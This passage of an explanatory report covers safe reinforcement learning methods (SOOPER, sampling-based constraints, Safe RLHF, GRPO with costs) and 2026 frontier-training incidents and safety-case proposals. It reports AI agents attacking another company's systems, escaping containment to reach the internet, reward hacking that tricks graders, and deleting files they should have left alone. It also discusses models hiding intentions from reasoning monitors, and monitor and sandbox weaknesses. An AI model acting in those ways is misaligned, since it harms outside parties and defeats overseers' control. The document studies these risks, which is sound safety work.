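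When L is unknown, one suggestion is to start with an overestimate and lower it until the zone becomes useful, without going below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because a value that is too low also produces a large zone. Recorded data can help estimate L only if it covers the region where the steepest changes occur.

### Starting from a cautious policy

The states and actions of a race car with continuous steering and speed cannot all be listed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a set of safe states. This prior policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. It may be slow or earn little reward, but it must keep the expected cost within the limit under every model consistent with the initial knowledge.

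Their algorithm, SOOPER, trains a second policy to earn more reward and uses the prior as a fallback. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. The agent carries out the proposal only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q_c(s, a) < d,

where t is the number of steps taken, Q_c is the cautious estimate and d is the limit. Otherwise the prior chooses the action. Suppose the limit is 5, the discounted cost so far is 2 and γᵗ is 0.5. An estimate of 5 gives 4.5, so the proposal passes. An estimate of 7 gives 5.5, so the prior takes over. Unlike a shield that judges each state separately, this rule counts the risk the agent has already taken.

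The estimate is cautious because it adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of each step. If the penalty weight is 2, a step with a predicted cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 counts as 0.7. This penalty shrinks as the agent collects data, whereas critics trained to be cautious raise the estimated risk of a policy's actions in general.

SOOPER, by contrast, treats uncertainty about reward as a reason to explore. It trains the second policy in a learned model of the environment, where accidents do no damage, and adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states. The bonus also draws the agent to states that seem to offer little reward, because data from them may make the cost estimates less cautious and allow better routes.

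A simulated attempt ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior would earn from that point. If that estimate is 4 and a route that avoids the takeover earns 6, the policy learns to take that route. If no route that avoids the takeover earns more than 4, the policy does no worse by handing over to the prior.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. They also prove that the regret, which is the total return lost compared with always using the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. Earlier guarantees often covered only the final policy and allowed very poor performance before that.

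The theorems require Gaussian noise, known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and true dynamics that lie within the model's confidence bounds. The penalty weight required by the proof can be very large. It is about 5,900 for a system with four state measurements, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1, γ = 0.99 and bounds two standard deviations wide. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of every step, so the agent could hardly ever leave the prior.

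In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread of predictions across an ensemble of neural networks trained to predict the same thing. In five simulated tasks, they trained the prior with altered dynamics and then let the agent learn with the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and its reward was similar to or higher than that of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when the agent had to swing up a pole using only camera images, and when the prior was learned from 2 million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task.

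Another experiment used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tires. The car received a new command 60 times a second, and both its measurements and its controls were delayed. The prior came from a simple physical simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

### One policy, many possible worlds

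A penalty on every uncertain step can rule out policies that would be safe under any plausible dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws several complete models at random and requires a policy to meet the cost limit in each of them. For example, if the limit is 18 and there are three models, a policy with predicted costs of 12, 15 and 19 fails because it exceeds the limit in one model, although its average is only 15.3. A policy with costs of 14, 16 and 17 passes, even though its average is higher, at 15.7. Ranking the two policies by their highest predicted cost therefore reverses their order by average cost.

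The reasoning behind this is that, with enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the truth. Nobody knows which one, so the policy has to be safe in all of them. Even the closest model is slightly wrong, and the method allows for this by lowering the limit by

Δ = ζ √n × T² C / σ,

where ζ (zeta) is the permitted error of the closest model, n is the number of state measurements, T is the length of an episode, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the noise. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, Δ is 200,000ζ. To lower the limit by only 1, the model's error may be no more than 0.000005.

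Few random models are that close. If one in 22,000 is close enough, the designer needs about 66,000 samples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. Vignola and colleagues call their bound on the number of samples a conservative worst case, and used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes. After each episode, the algorithm cuts back any part of a sampled model that lies outside the latest confidence bounds. As long as the bounds hold, this can only bring the model closer to the truth.

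Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses the one with the highest reward in the average model. To ensure exploration, the algorithm requires the policy to visit states whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum, rather than adding an exploration bonus. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, there is little left to learn and the algorithm stops exploring.

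Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm selects keeps its expected cost within the limit, and that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is close to the best one the agent could reach from the initial safe policies through gradual changes that always keep a small safety margin. The algorithm may miss a better policy if unsafe ones separate it from these. The proofs require Gaussian noise, dynamics that a Gaussian process with known settings can describe, and at least one safe policy to start from.

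In simulation, the agent had to swing up a pendulum in one task and a pole on a moving cart in the other. It came close to the best possible return and met the cost limit at every stage in five training runs per task. An agent that only ensured the limit was met in the average model exceeded it on both tasks. This comparison supports checking several models, but the main experiments drew each step's outcome separately instead of following one complete model through an episode, and the theorems don't cover this method. In a separate test, the procedure from the proof also caused no violations, again with only 30 samples.

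### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

The guarantees of SOOPER and the sampling method depend on confidence bounds that contain the true dynamics. For a Gaussian process, a theorem ensures this if its assumptions hold, but there is no such theorem for an ensemble of neural networks. The networks can all make the same wrong prediction, as the two critics in CARE-VI could, and the agent then treats it as reliable. Vignola and colleagues state that their neural version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

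That version used five networks and began with a model trained on recorded data. In simulated tasks from Safety Gym and another benchmark, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. Vignola and colleagues ran each experiment 25 times, with five training runs from each of five starting models. MBPO, a similar method whose safety constraint did not account for uncertainty, exceeded the limit on some tasks.

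Using the same kind of race car as in the SOOPER experiment, the researchers first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but slow policy, then ran 75 episodes of training and repeated the training until they had three runs. The car earned more reward than with the starting policy and stayed within its cost limit. A version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher costs.

Here the cost was the energy lost in collisions with the tires, and the limit of 15 deliberately allowed light contact, so a car could touch an obstacle and still count as "safe". The published curves show averages over the three runs, with standard errors, so an average within the limit doesn't mean that every run met it. For example, costs of 5, 8 and 26 would average 13, even though one run far exceeded the limit.

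SOOPER and the sampling method also assume that somebody resets the system after each episode. On the track, a person can put the car back at the start. Nobody can fetch a rover on Mars, so a limit on its expected cost does not replace returnability. Both papers leave learning without resets to future work.

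## Training language-model agents in 2026

The researchers measured the race car's harm as the energy lost in collisions. Harm is harder to score when the agent is a language model. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on it also writes tool calls, which a program carries out to run commands, make searches or change files. The same command to delete a folder may do exactly what the user wanted or destroy somebody's work.

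There are also too many actions to list in a table. The table for the cliff grid had 148 entries, whereas a ten-token tool call has about 10⁴⁷ possible forms if the model chooses each token from 50,000.

In training, a language model is usually scored only at the end of a response or attempt. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method by Dai and colleagues for training chatbots, every token except the last has a reward and a cost of zero, and the last token receives the score for the whole response. An agent that makes forty tool calls may also get a single score for the entire attempt. A critic can estimate the value of the intermediate steps, as one did for the text game ALFWorld, but many current training methods don't use one.

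### Rewards compared within a group

PPO, one of the algorithms in the Safety Gym comparison, trains a critic alongside the policy and uses it to estimate each action's advantage. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the advantage is the action's value minus the state's value. For a language model, the critic is often another copy of the model, which takes up a lot of memory.

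Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 in its work on mathematical reasoning. For each task, the model makes a group of G attempts, and a grader gives each one a reward r. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = [ r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ] / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Two further terms keep each update small and the model close to its starting point. For agents, as in *SmartSnap* (2025), an attempt is the whole sequence of steps.

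Four groups of four attempts show what the formula keeps and what it discards.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| −10, −9, −10, −10 | −9.75 | 0.433 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00433 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| −10, −10, −10, −10 | −10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose a reward of 1 means a correct answer and −10 a seriously harmful one. The least bad answer in the second group gets the same advantage as the correct answer in the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely relative to other answers to the same prompt. The advantage reflects the order and relative spacing of the rewards, but not their level. In the last group, the formula would divide by zero because all four rewards are equal. Programs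 usually avoid this by adding a tiny number to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from four equally harmful answers.

PPO's advantages don't show the level of reward either. With an exact critic, the best answer would have an advantage of 0.75 in both of the first two groups. This is fine if the aim is only to improve the policy, because moving from −10 to −9 is an improvement. But PPO's critic would still give an estimate of −9.75, which a designer could compare with a limit, while a designer using GRPO has to check the raw rewards.

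GRPO also discards the size of the gap. In the third group, PPO's advantage for the best answer would be only 0.0075, while GRPO's is again 1.73. A grading error of 0.01 can therefore have as much effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues' classifier instead gave little weight to choices between nearly equal actions. The argument for normalizing, set out in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), is that it emphasizes differences between answers and so keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are rare.

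Training reinforces rare successes especially strongly. If one attempt in a group of G succeeds and the rest fail, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four attempts and 3.87 for sixteen. This helps when the success is real, but the formula reinforces an attempt that only tricked the grader just as strongly, which is harmful. Researchers call such trickery reward hacking. Every step of an attempt also gets the same advantage, so if an agent deletes a file it should have left alone and then completes the task, training makes the deletion more likely along with the useful steps.

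### A separate model for harm

Safe RLHF keeps track of the level of harm by scoring it separately from helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harmfulness. The policy then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Safe RLHF solves with the Lagrangian method, using a moving average of recent cost scores to adjust the multiplier λ. It divides the combined update by 1 + λ, so with λ = 3 the reward has a quarter of the weight and the cost has three quarters.

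*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from the aim of keeping the cost of every possible response below zero, but explains that this is too hard to enforce with neural networks. Safe RLHF and many later methods therefore limit the expected cost, which allows some harmful responses.

The cost model also learns from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The "dead zone" experiments on robots showed that costs learned this way can order every pair correctly and still be too low on average.

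*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that tighten the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the average is within the limit. For example, if the limit is zero and 400 sampled responses have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% upper bound on the average is about 0.06. A test of this kind would reject the policy because that bound is above zero. RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of costs, which makes it harder for many harmless responses to offset a few very harmful ones.

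*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty weight that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. This avoids one of the objections to fixed penalties. In the earlier example, action A earned 10 and failed 10% of the time, action B earned 8 and never failed, and the limit was a 5% failure rate. An ordinary penalty of 30 per failure makes the agent always take B and earn 8. If the same penalty applies only to failures in excess of 5%, the agent can take each action half the time and earn 9 with no penalty. Taking A one percentage point more often would add 0.02 in reward and 0.03 in penalty. Any weight above 20 leads to the same policy, so the designer only needs to choose a large enough weight, not an exact one. The result still depends on the cost estimates, and a small batch can fall below the limit by chance.

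### Adding costs to group comparisons

According to *SafeDojo* (2026), subtracting a penalty from each reward before GRPO normalizes the rewards has the usual weaknesses of a fixed penalty. SafeDojo trains robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, but the same calculation would apply to a language-model agent.

Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, with a reward of 1, and is also the only unsafe one, with a cost of 1. The other three have a reward and a cost of zero. SafeDojo normalizes rewards and costs separately and then combines the two advantages with a multiplier. If it subtracts the weighted cost advantage from the reward advantage, the unsafe success gets these totals:

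| Weight on cost | Penalty subtracted before normalizing | Reward and cost normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.73 | +0.87 |
| 0.9 | +1.73 | +0.17 |
| 1.1 | −1.73 | −0.17 |
| 2.0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

If the penalty is applied before normalization, it has no effect until it changes the ranking of the attempts, at which point it fully reverses the update. If the reward and penalty are normalized separately, the update weakens gradually as the penalty's weight increases.

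SafeDojo raises the multiplier, which controls how much safety counts, when the average cost exceeds a set limit. It compares costs within each group to determine which attempts become less likely. If all four attempts in a group are equally unsafe, their cost advantages are zero, and even a very large multiplier can't steer the model away from them.

SafeDojo generates its attempts in a learned model of the world, where accidents do no damage. By contrast, language-model agents in 2026 were often trained and tested on computer systems that could give them access to other people's machines if a safeguard failed.

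### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In September, an OpenAI research model gained unauthorized internet access from what *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) describes as a training environment. OpenAI paused frontier training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and again in September. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its models had also reached outside systems from test environments, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was proactive and not a response to an incident.

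Unlike evaluation, training changes the model and can reinforce whatever it did. If an attempt that includes an unauthorized step earns a high reward, GRPO makes that step more likely in later attempts.

The available explanations don't attribute the incidents to errors in how the models ranked actions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training practices in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not contain highly capable models using only sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a program can reach.

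### What a safety case would have to show

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

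Some of the proposals concern what training rewards. People and AI agents would review training tasks and repair those that a model can exploit for a high score, and developers would adjust graders to penalize such exploits. In a group of sixteen attempts, the penalty could turn the +3.87 advantage for a successful exploit into a negative number. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning. Developers would also track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and would not let it advance if this recognition exceeded a set threshold.

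Other measures are meant for cases where training still produces a misaligned model. Developers would strengthen the sandbox and the systems around it, have models attack both to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. A live monitor would look for misaligned actions and alert a person on call. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

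*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes who would approve a training run. A colleague who did not help write the case first looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers would investigate how training produced the behavior and publish their findings.

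In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the list a large improvement but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted developers to count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting only successful violations would miss a model whose repeated attempts are all blocked.

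### How far the comparison with safe exploration holds

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 after tightening security and blocking internet access. In its November account, OpenAI explains that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it can't yet be sure of a model's alignment. On the cliff grid, this would be like building a wall along the edge and posting a guard instead of estimating the risk of each move.

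The sandbox, like a shield, works regardless of the values the agent assigns to its actions. But nobody can compute a shield for 10⁴⁷ possible tool calls, so developers attack the sandbox to find gaps. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are none. In October, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

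The trade-off between false-safe and false-unsafe errors applies again to the monitor. Suppose 100 out of a million actions are misaligned, and the monitor flags 99% of these and 1% of the harmless ones. It misses one misaligned action but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred is real. A stricter alert threshold might flag 90% of the misaligned actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would reduce false alarms to about 1,000 but miss ten misaligned actions. The first setting is closer to the high recall, meaning few misses, recommended in OpenAI's guidelines. Unlike a veto, an alert that arrives after an action can't prevent the first step of an incident, though it can shorten the incident.

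The dispute over how much harm training may cause resembles the one over how to define safe exploration. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who objected that OpenAI takes training as given and tries to minimize incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, which amounts to demanding no violations. Mowshowitz replied that some expected interference would be acceptable if the possible damage were bounded and OpenAI could and did pay for it, but that unbounded damage might be very different. A limit on expected damage makes sense only if somebody can estimate the worst cases, which is much harder for an agent with internet access than for a car among tires.

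In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company. One claim it will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. For this, it will have access to training data, selected models and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.
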